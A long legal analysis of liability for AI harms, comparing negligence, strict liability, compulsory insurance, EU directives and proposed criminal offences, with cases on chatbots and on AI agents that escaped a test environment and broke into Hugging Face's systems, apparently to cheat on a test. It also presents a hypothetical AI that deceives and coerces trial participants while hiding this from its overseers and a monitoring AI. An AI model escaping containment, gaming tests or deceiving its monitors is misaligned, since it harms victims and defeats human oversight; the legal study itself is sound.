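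Other plaintiffs may have nothing so definite to point to. If an agent learns in training to break out of test environments, even its developer may not know which change to the training would have prevented it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan suggests borrowing a rule from product liability. When a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the company did wrong. Judges could adopt this rule without a new statute, so it is compatible with relying on the courts, but plaintiffs cannot count on it until judges do so.

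Ramakrishnan offers the fullest recent defence of negligence as the main basis for AI liability, arguing that it takes better account than stricter rules of the benefits an activity brings to other people. For example, a developer captures only part of the value of a model that helps researchers find new drugs. Making the developer pay for every accident could therefore discourage work that is worthwhile overall, whereas negligence leaves a careful developer free to continue.

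### Harm through someone else's hands

Much of the danger from frontier AI involves users misusing a model. Courts tend to find that a third party's misuse breaks the chain of causation if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many forms of AI misuse are foreseeable, partly because AI companies warn about them. They also note that courts have allowed suits against manufacturers for failing to install reasonable safeguards against misuse. But some courts have protected gun makers even where misuse was foreseeable, partly because they thought allowing such suits would be bad for society. Courts could give AI developers similar protection in some states but not others.

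Two sets of cases may test whether existing law is enough. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The other cases concern Suzanne Adams, 83, whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). A second suit concerns the son's death. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause it while the state case over Adams's death went ahead, accusing OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law", according to Courthouse News. The ruling was procedural and did not decide who was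 to blame.

OpenAI can foresee that a few of its hundreds of millions of users will be violent, but usually not which ones. Its liability may depend on whether a court requires it to have foreseen the particular attack or only attacks of that kind. Pursuing the gunman or the hacker instead of the developer works only if the police can find that person and that person can pay. If courts widely adopt this approach, developers will have little financial reason to make misuse harder.

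### Products, platforms and speech

Courts have usually declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object. Conway's ruling suggests that apps like Character.AI can be products, and K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes the early AI cases as testing this distinction. If ChatGPT is a service, the Raines lose their strict liability claims but can still argue negligence. California's litigation over social media shows that negligence may be enough. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims against the platforms but allowed negligence claims to continue, and in March 2026 a jury awarded one young woman $6 million. Product liability is also poorly suited to harm during internal testing, when the company has not yet sold anything.

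Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It protects a forum from liability for most of what its users post. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer has trouble arguing that they came from someone else. Microsoft did not raise the defence in a case over an AI system that allegedly confused a man with another person. The defence would be stronger if a chatbot only repeated what it found on a website. No court has definitively settled whether Section 230 protects chatbot developers.

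The First Amendment could matter more, because a higher court might disagree with Conway and treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. Neither defence would help much with a cyberattack, because the company would be sued over what its agents did to somebody's computers, not over anything published or said. In this respect, existing law should be easier to apply to rogue agents than to chatbots.

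Even a developer that expects to win on these points has reasons to be careful. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that, long before it wins, a defendant may have to hand over records of its design decisions and internal tests and may feel pressure to settle. But settlements leave the law unclear. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that a final ruling often takes years. *Garcia* ended without a final ruling two years after Setzer's death.

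### From one death to many

The law developed in the chatbot cases would also matter after a much larger disaster. If the Raines persuade a jury that OpenAI should have kept its safeguard, the families of people who die in a later attack can use the same reasoning. General law can also put serious pressure on a large company when harm builds up over thousands of separate cases. About 1,600 plaintiffs are suing in the California social media litigation, and if each won $6 million, the total would be $9.6 billion.

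Causation may be harder to prove after a cyberattack or pandemic. Adam Raine's parents had his conversations, so they knew which model he had used and how it had responded. The victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone whose. In a pandemic, investigators would have to find the person who made the pathogen, recover that person's exchanges with a model and show that the model's help made a difference. Even then, judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. The company might also be unable to pay.

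Judges and juries will also have dozens of chatbot cases to help them work out what reasonable care requires, and developers can adjust as the rulings arrive. The first case over an attack that kills thousands of people, however, would come after the deaths. Near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face could give courts earlier practice, but only if somebody sues.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but ends by calling for regulation. Liability gives a company a reason not to look for dangers in its own models, because whatever it finds could become evidence against it. Society relies heavily on developers to discover those dangers, so Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate.

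## The case for stricter civil liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI and tort law, has more faith in liability than Ramakrishnan does but less faith in the negligence standard. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers should pay for the harm their models cause even if they took reasonable care. When a model does modest harm in a way that reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for that risk without requiring proof of malice. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. Weil would keep regulation, subsidies and treaties for problems that lawsuits cannot address.

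The argument starts from the fact that developers impose risks on people who have no say in them and get no payment for them. Economists usually recommend charging for such risks. A tax works for carbon dioxide because each tonne adds about the same amount to the danger and nobody can trace a flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks AI is the reverse, because nobody can say how much risk a given decision at an AI company adds, but investigators will often be able to trace the resulting harm to one system and its developer. This was possible for the attack on Hugging Face, though it may not be for a pandemic.

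### Liability without fault

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that under present law a developer is liable only if it skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Suppose OpenAI does all the usual testing before it releases a model, and someone gets round the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. OpenAI would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

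Anthropic proposed something close to this standard while California was considering SB 1047. It told lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices in a way that contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that best practices may not be good enough, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable models reliably safe. Sometimes the responsible decision is to wait for better methods, and a developer that can avoid liability by following current practice has little reason to wait.

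Strict liability also rewards a company for inventing precautions. Under negligence, a developer that already follows industry practice gains little legal protection from a better technique. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident, so each one it prevents saves it money. Weil thinks regulation has the same weakness as negligence, since regulators can require known safety practices but cannot easily make companies discover new ones.

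Weil would have courts treat the creation of powerful systems that nobody fully understands as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting or keeping a pet tiger, and others agree. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, relies on AI creators' admission that they do not know what their technology can do. Eight days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argued that nobody can fully remove the risk advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure.

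If this had been the law in July, Hugging Face would not have needed to show what a careful company would have done after finding a compromised system on July 5. Since OpenAI had admitted its models were responsible, the remaining dispute would have been about what Hugging Face lost and whether tort law compensates for that kind of loss.

Weil prefers legislation to waiting for judges to make these changes, because companies respond to the liability they expect and courts can announce a rule only when a case arises. Companies still have only a vague idea of what liability to expect. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

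### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue. The harm is limited, but whoever deployed the system probably could not have been confident that it would be. A system just as willing to deceive might have waited for a chance to do something much worse.

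Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, more than any company could pay. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, which comes to $20 million per participant. The company would owe $2.01 billion instead of $10 million.

Courts could practically collect these damages only after a near miss, because the catastrophe itself would bankrupt the company. The method therefore depends on near misses being fairly common. It would also give victims a much stronger reason to sue. Hugging Face had little to gain from claiming the cost of a two-and-a-half-day break-in, but it might have sued if a jury could also have made OpenAI pay for the risk to hospitals and power grids.

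Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil expects plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The constitutional limit on the size of awards is harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy due process. Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the participants could together recover $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5% of the $2 billion.

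Weil acknowledges that courts have resisted high multiples but notes that some precedents support them. The most helpful is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld an award more than 500 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have harmed its victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of Weil's $2 billion is for risk to such people. A legislature could make the developer pay a penalty to the state instead, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

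Another difficulty is that the punitive award depends heavily on the 0.2% estimate. The award would be $200 million if the jury chose 0.02% and $20 billion if it chose 2%. Weil accepts that the estimate is hard to make and has encouraged AI safety researchers to develop ways of making it. But any programme to reduce AI risk assumes some estimate of the danger, and a regulator has to make one before anything has gone wrong, whereas the jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair reply, but the jury needs a more precise estimate. A regulator who requires a $5 million test only has to believe that the test is worth more than $5 million, while the jury's figure directly determines what the company pays.

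A developer might also avoid the lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. In the clinical trial, a person phoning every volunteer would probably have discovered the coercion, but the system would have been just as deceptive. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest way to prevent small harms may do little to prevent catastrophic ones, but sees no strong reason to expect this.

### What a developer might stop offering

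Ramakrishnan's main objection, that strict liability ignores a model's benefits to other people, is strongest when someone other than the developer misuses or modifies the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into a crypto wallet and steal from it. Another makes email so efficient that a criminal can send malware to many more computers. A university carelessly adapts its copy of a third model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. If developers were strictly liable for every misuse or bad modification, they would have to pay in all these cases. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make them do so.

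A frontier model has so many uses that its developer can't foresee most of the ways people might misuse it, and would have trouble insuring against them. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI, where the developer gives up control of the model, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to do the work itself.

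Weil replies that strict liability discourages a project only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. If a project benefits the public in ways that do not earn the developer money, the government can pay for those benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes. Excusing the developer from paying for part of the harm it causes is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it helps dangerous projects as much as useful ones. Shavell has made a similar argument for combining strict liability with subsidies.

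Ramakrishnan thinks this misses the small decisions that liability affects. Consider a user who asks how much of a common medicine is safe to take. Suppose, using invented figures, that answering earns the developer 1 cent, is worth 10 cents to the user and carries an expected harm of 3 cents, because a few people will use the information to hurt themselves. Society gains 8 cents from the answer, but under strict liability the developer loses 2 cents, so it trains the model to refuse. A billion-dollar research grant would not change that decision. The government would have to pay for this particular kind of answer, and would need to know what it was worth. Under negligence, a court could find that giving the answer was reasonable, and the developer would owe nothing.

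Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about ordinary answers. Weil could concede this without much weakening the case for strict liability, which rests mainly on rare and very large harms. Nobody benefits when an agent breaks into a stranger's computers. The obvious compromise is to apply strict liability only to the most dangerous things a model can do.

### Where abnormal danger begins

That compromise requires someone to decide which capabilities count. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated software, and one that can find flaws only in simple software. Each is less dangerous than the one before, but no natural boundary separates them. To decide where strict liability should begin, a court would have to weigh the harm each capability is likely to do against the reasons for releasing it. Ramakrishnan points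 out that courts already do this in negligence cases.

Existing doctrine creates further problems. Courts have usually applied the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, and have refused to extend it to those who sell them. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential modern summary of the law, also excludes activities in common use. Only a few companies can build frontier models today, but Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread. Once they spread, releasing a model that can find software flaws might help defenders more than attackers, and a rule that ignored this benefit would become harder to justify.

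Legislatures can ignore the doctrine and draw a line wherever they like. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A line based on that capability would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, and would leave most injuries to negligence law, including nearly all of those in the chatbot cases.

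### Letting the malfunction count as evidence

In a manuscript from July 2026, Weil argues that negligence law fails when a model does something harmful that current science could not have predicted or prevented, because the plaintiff cannot name a precaution that was available. Ramakrishnan, who quotes the manuscript, answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had used the defence that its model's misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A jury might treat that defence as a reason to punish the company for releasing the model.

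Ramakrishnan would borrow a malfunction doctrine from product liability to help plaintiffs who struggle to show what the developer did wrong. It resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, an old negligence doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto someone in the street.

Courts could define a malfunction as conduct by the model that resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or that violates a clear expectation of safety among its users or others. Encouraging a user to commit suicide or breaking into Hugging Face would meet either definition. In the milder version of the doctrine, the jury could then find OpenAI careless without further proof, but would not have to. In the stronger version, OpenAI would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

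The rule would also help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert to testify. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them and may still hold their shares, or depend on them for access to models. According to Weil, even a plaintiff who proves that a developer skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody can trace how the model reached its decision. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In cases about missing warnings, for example, they let juries presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

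Another gap is that negligence law protects people against purely financial loss in only a few circumstances. If a developer's carelessness leads its sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer has lost only money and so may have no claim in negligence. The same limit could affect a company whose data an agent has stolen. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do what criminal law or the law of intentional wrongs forbids people to do.

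These changes would bring negligence close to strict liability in the cases that worry Weil most. The main difference is that a developer that took reasonable care could still win. Ramakrishnan considers this an advantage even for the largest harms, because a company facing insolvency can still improve its chances by being careful. Weil would see it as a return to best practices. Ramakrishnan is open to narrow strict product liability for clear malfunctions, so the two disagree less about rogue agents than about misuse.

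### Compulsory insurance

Weil wants developers to be insured partly because their leaders may be too optimistic to respond to the threat of a lawsuit. A developer that could not buy an affordable policy, or raise enough capital from investors to cover the risk, would not be allowed to deploy its model. Developers that did deploy would start paying for the risk at deployment, before any accident. Weil admits that this is partly regulation before deployment. Weil also opposes capping developers' liability the way the United States caps liability for nuclear plants.

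Insurance can make a company more or less careful. A company that has passed a risk to an insurer has less reason to avoid it, a problem called moral hazard. The insurer can respond by charging riskier customers more, requiring customers to pay part of any loss, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them unless they meet safety standards. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but they have also cut prices to win customers, rewarded superficial compliance and encouraged policyholders to hide information.

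Trout expects insurance to do the most good where companies face little other pressure to prevent harm. A company that sells a faulty product can lose its customers, so insurance adds little. It adds more when a catastrophe would hurt third parties, particularly if the company could not pay for the damage, expects a government bailout, or has founders who underestimate rare dangers. Trout finds several of these conditions in frontier AI, along with competition for market share that draws money away from safety.

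The market is unlikely to solve this by itself, because ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. A broad requirement to carry some AI insurance could therefore produce a lot of cover for routine claims and none for the disasters that justified it. Trout instead proposes requiring only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophic risks. This would encourage them to form a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others. Trout's employer underwrites AI risks and has an interest in the subject, but it did not fund the research.

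Trout would also forbid a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns. Weil's exception for companies with enough capital creates a similar weakness, because the richest developers could avoid the cautious outside insurer that the policy is meant to involve. Even a good insurer would face Weil's estimation problem, because it would have to price the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

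### Two European directives

The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the new version, Directive 2024/2853, into national law. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still arguing over whether it is one. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for their financial losses. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

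The victim must still show that the product was defective, but a court will presume a defect if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. This presumption is close to the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's doctrine. Yet the directive is less strict than Weil's proposal, because a developer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. A developer would try that defence in cases such as unpredictable behaviour by a new model, where Weil most wants it to pay.

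The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. Stanciuc reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

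The attacks by AI agents reopened the argument. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Italian Socialist MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. When the European Parliament debated the matter in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, although parts of it are not yet in force.

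Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new law to cover testing and development as well as finished products. The updated product liability directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates only individuals and OpenAI had not put the agents on the market when they broke in.

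## The case for new criminal offences

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about when a developer should owe damages, but under either plan a developer that loses in court only has to pay money. A person who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face could have gone to prison. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) has some sympathy for Weil's plan but objects that damages only move money between two parties and do not condemn what the company did. Slabe proposes a new crime because no existing one squarely fits the attack.

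### An act and a guilty mind

Most crimes require a guilty mind as well as a wrongful act. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, the defendant must usually have acted knowingly, that is, aware of the facts that made the act criminal. For some crimes recklessness is enough, so a defendant who knew of a serious risk and took it anyway can be guilty. Someone who helps another person commit a crime is normally guilty only if they wanted the crime to succeed.

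An AI agent can break into a computer, but prosecutors can't charge it, because it is not a legal person. Criminal courts also have no accepted way to find that software had a guilty mind. The people who built the agent may not have known about the break-in until it was over.

A company has no mind of its own, so courts convict it by attributing a person's crime to it. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court held that a company is guilty of crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The English rule is narrower, even though Parliament recently widened it, and generally requires the offender to be a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority. If a junior engineer knowingly let an AI agent break into another company's systems, an American developer could be guilty, but an English one probably would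 not be. If no human knew what the agent was doing, neither rule clearly applies.

### Ignoring a known danger

Prosecutors have sometimes tried to convict manufacturers of recklessness. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, arguing that executives had known about the flaw and left it in place to save money. The jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" against Uber and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

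Just Security contrasts these cases with that of Marjorie Knoller, whom a California jury convicted of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had been told repeatedly to muzzle and train the dogs, which had been involved in about 30 earlier incidents. A developer might have to behave about as badly to be convicted, for example by refusing to add feasible, widely recognized safeguards after repeated warnings that its model was contributing to a specific and serious harm. OpenAI allegedly had warnings too, since agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face, but those escapes had not endangered anyone's life.

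A charge of reckless endangerment would not require a death. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, a person commits this crime by recklessly doing something that may put someone else in danger of death or serious injury. Suppose a developer's own evaluation shows that its model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and executives release the model with safeguards they know users can get around. A prosecutor could charge the executives before anyone made the weapon. The usual rules for attributing a crime to a company would also work, because the executives are people who can be reckless, and they acted for the company.

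The prosecutor would have to convince a jury that the executives understood the danger and that the model's benefits did not justify it. The defence would argue that the danger depended on a stranger's decision to commit a crime. A developer that had never run the evaluation would be harder to convict than one that had, which strengthens Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers. The Model Penal Code also treats reckless endangerment as a misdemeanor, so a fine might mean little to a large company. The charge would fit the Hugging Face attack poorly, because the agents stole information without putting anyone in physical danger.

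### Computer-crime law

One provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and then recklessly causes damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggest that it might apply to a developer. They argue that a company could be reckless if it turned off a model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it some route to the internet. But the provision requires the access itself to be intentional, even though the damage need only be reckless. OpenAI could have been very careless about containing its agents without intending them to enter anybody else's computers.

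Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction after his self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The case would help a prosecutor if a company blamed its software. But Morris wrote his program to spread to other people's computers, while OpenAI set up its test to keep the agents contained.

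The result could depend on what the company knew beforehand. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) treats a user who tells an agent to hack as guilty in the ordinary way, with the agent as the tool. If the instructions were vague, a court might ask whether a break-in was so foreseeable that using the agent amounted to knowing participation. The hardest case to prosecute is one where nobody expected or authorized what the agent did. Even then, evidence that the company had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could help show knowledge. So could evidence that it had deliberately avoided confirming the facts (willful blindness). OpenAI's decision to resume its tests two days after taking a compromised system offline would be important evidence on this point.

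A civil case under the same statute suggests what clearer knowledge would look like. Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI browser that used shoppers' passwords to enter their Amazon accounts. A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. The judge relied heavily on evidence that the visits had continued after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. A developer that kept running its agents after a victim complained would be in a similar position.

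In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. As Alston & Bird points out, the order does not extend the federal hacking statute to new conduct. English prosecutors would have much the same trouble, because the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain unauthorized access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) raises the question of whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that could cause real-world cyber harm.

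### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI helped a person commit murder in the mass shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that, according to Uthmeier, the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) adds that Ikner asked how many victims it would take to get media attention.

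Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Florida's attorney general said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." This theory has an advantage over a hacking charge because a human is accused of the main crime. But ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors still need someone at OpenAI whose guilty mind they can attribute to the company.

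Two federal prosecutions discussed by Just Security show how hard it may be to convict a company or its officers of helping customers commit crimes. Staff at the website Backpage edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its rules. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. The Justice Department dropped that case four days into the trial.

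OpenAI's defence resembles FedEx's. In a statement quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, it called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that had given factual answers available elsewhere and had not encouraged anything illegal. The comparison is imperfect because FedEx delivered parcels that other people had packed, while ChatGPT composed its answers for Ikner. But nothing made public shows that anyone at OpenAI read those answers before the shooting or wanted it to happen. Uthmeier also argues that the questions should have led to a warning to the police. That may be a good argument for negligence, but failing to warn does not by itself show an intent to help.

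The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats and cooperation with the police, a list of employees who worked on ChatGPT, and charts of its management on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. Prosecutors could use these to work out who was responsible for what. In September, Uthmeier said that you "can't lock up a company behind bars" and that his office was examining how much executives had known.

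The state's civil suit against OpenAI and Altman, which Uthmeier filed on June 1, is a separate case. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). None of these three requires proof that anyone wanted a crime to happen. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in the complaint that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's safety policies. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The request to halt work on new models is part of this suit (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026).

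The criminal investigation was still open in September, and no charges have become public since. On September 8, Uthmeier proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose AI products take part in crimes. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that it would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes such a product, and that legislators would probably not consider it before March. The proposal suggests some doubt about whether the present law is enough, though Uthmeier may simply want a stronger one.

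Uthmeier's office did not release the full text, and The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that important details were missing. The text will have to specify what a company must have known or intended to be convicted. If prosecutors must prove that executives knew about a particular crime, the law will add little. If they don't have to prove that the company knew anything or was careless, OpenAI could be convicted whenever ChatGPT contributed to a crime, however good its safeguards were.

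### Treating an AI system like an employee

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would change the rule of attribution. As Slabe describes the proposal, courts would treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own when the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Existing crimes would then apply to companies that use AI much as they do to companies with human employees. A court could look for a pattern of harmful conduct to establish a guilty mind.

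Control and benefit would both be open to argument in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI owned the agents and could shut them down, but it had lost control of where they went. It is also unclear whether OpenAI benefited, because the agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test whose results it wanted to be accurate. A court could still find that OpenAI benefited from the testing programme as a whole. Judges have long decided similar questions about employees who disobey orders, but they would have to work out new answers for software.

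Slabe considers the idea elegant but objects that a company's precautions would not affect its guilt, because whatever the agent did would count as the company's act. A pattern of harmful conduct could also be difficult and expensive to prove, and prosecutors would still have to fit an AI system's behaviour into crimes that legislators wrote with people in mind.

### An offence of failing to prevent harm

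Slabe's alternative is a failure-to-prevent offence, which makes an organization guilty if it did not stop a specified harm, unless it proves it took reasonable precautions. British companies can already be prosecuted for failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud. The fraud offence, section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, applies to large organizations. The prosecution must prove that someone associated with the organization, such as an employee, committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organization is then guilty unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

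Section 199 still requires a human to commit a crime. Slabe proposes an offence without that requirement. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Using the system inside the company would count as deployment, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that it had not released the model. The prosecution would not have to prove any knowledge or intent on the part of the AI system or anyone at the company.

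The company can then defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm. It has to prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that its claim is more likely than not to be true. The burden is on the company because it has the evidence. California says its subpoenas produced very little from OpenAI, but a company relying on this defence would need to produce its records to avoid conviction.

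Suppose Congress creates the offence and sets the loss threshold at $10 million. A developer has agents searching for flaws in its own software. Some of them escape and shut down a hospital group's records system for two days, which costs the hospitals $40 million. The prosecution can prove its case by tracing the attack to the developer's agents and proving the loss, without finding an engineer who knew about the attack.

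The developer would probably be convicted if monitors had caught agents reaching the internet three times that month, and managers had closed one route and restarted the work the same afternoon. It would have a good defence if it had cut off internet access, paid outside experts to attack the test environment and stopped work at the first alarm, but the agents had still escaped through a flaw nobody had found.

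The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose the jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the company's precautions were unreasonable. If the prosecution had to prove this beyond reasonable doubt, the jury would have to acquit. Under the proposed offence, the company must show that its precautions were probably reasonable, so the jury would have to convict.

The wording of the defence also needs work. Slabe first describes it as requiring "reasonable precautions" but later writes that the company must have taken "all reasonable care". A developer that did nearly everything right but decided against a second monitoring system might have taken reasonable precautions but not all reasonable care. Similarly, the first element covers harm that an AI system "caused", but elsewhere the article refers to harm it "materially contributed to". The difference could decide whether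 the offence covers a case like the Florida shooting, in which a person fired the gun.

American courts would have to consider whether the reversed burden is constitutional. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a defendant prove an affirmative defence, but the prosecution must still prove every element of the crime. Slabe describes the proposal as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden reversed. A defendant could use that description to argue that negligence is an element of the crime, which the prosecution must prove.

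### Making executives answer

The Supreme Court has let prosecutors convict senior officers without proving that they took part in a violation or even knew about it. *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) concerned the head of a company that shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. *United States v. Park* (1975) concerned the president of a supermarket chain whose warehouse had rodents. The Court upheld both convictions because the officers were responsible for preventing such violations, though an officer could escape conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent them.

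If a similar rule covered the hospital attack, the executive in charge of testing could be guilty without having seen the three alarms, but a junior engineer with no authority to stop the work would not be. *Dotterweich* and *Park* applied a food and drug statute, however, and prosecutors would need a comparable AI statute to use the same reasoning. Slabe cites the cases mainly to show that American law can separate the harmful act from fault. The proposed offence would apply to the company, so a legislature that wanted executives to be liable as well would have to add a provision for them.

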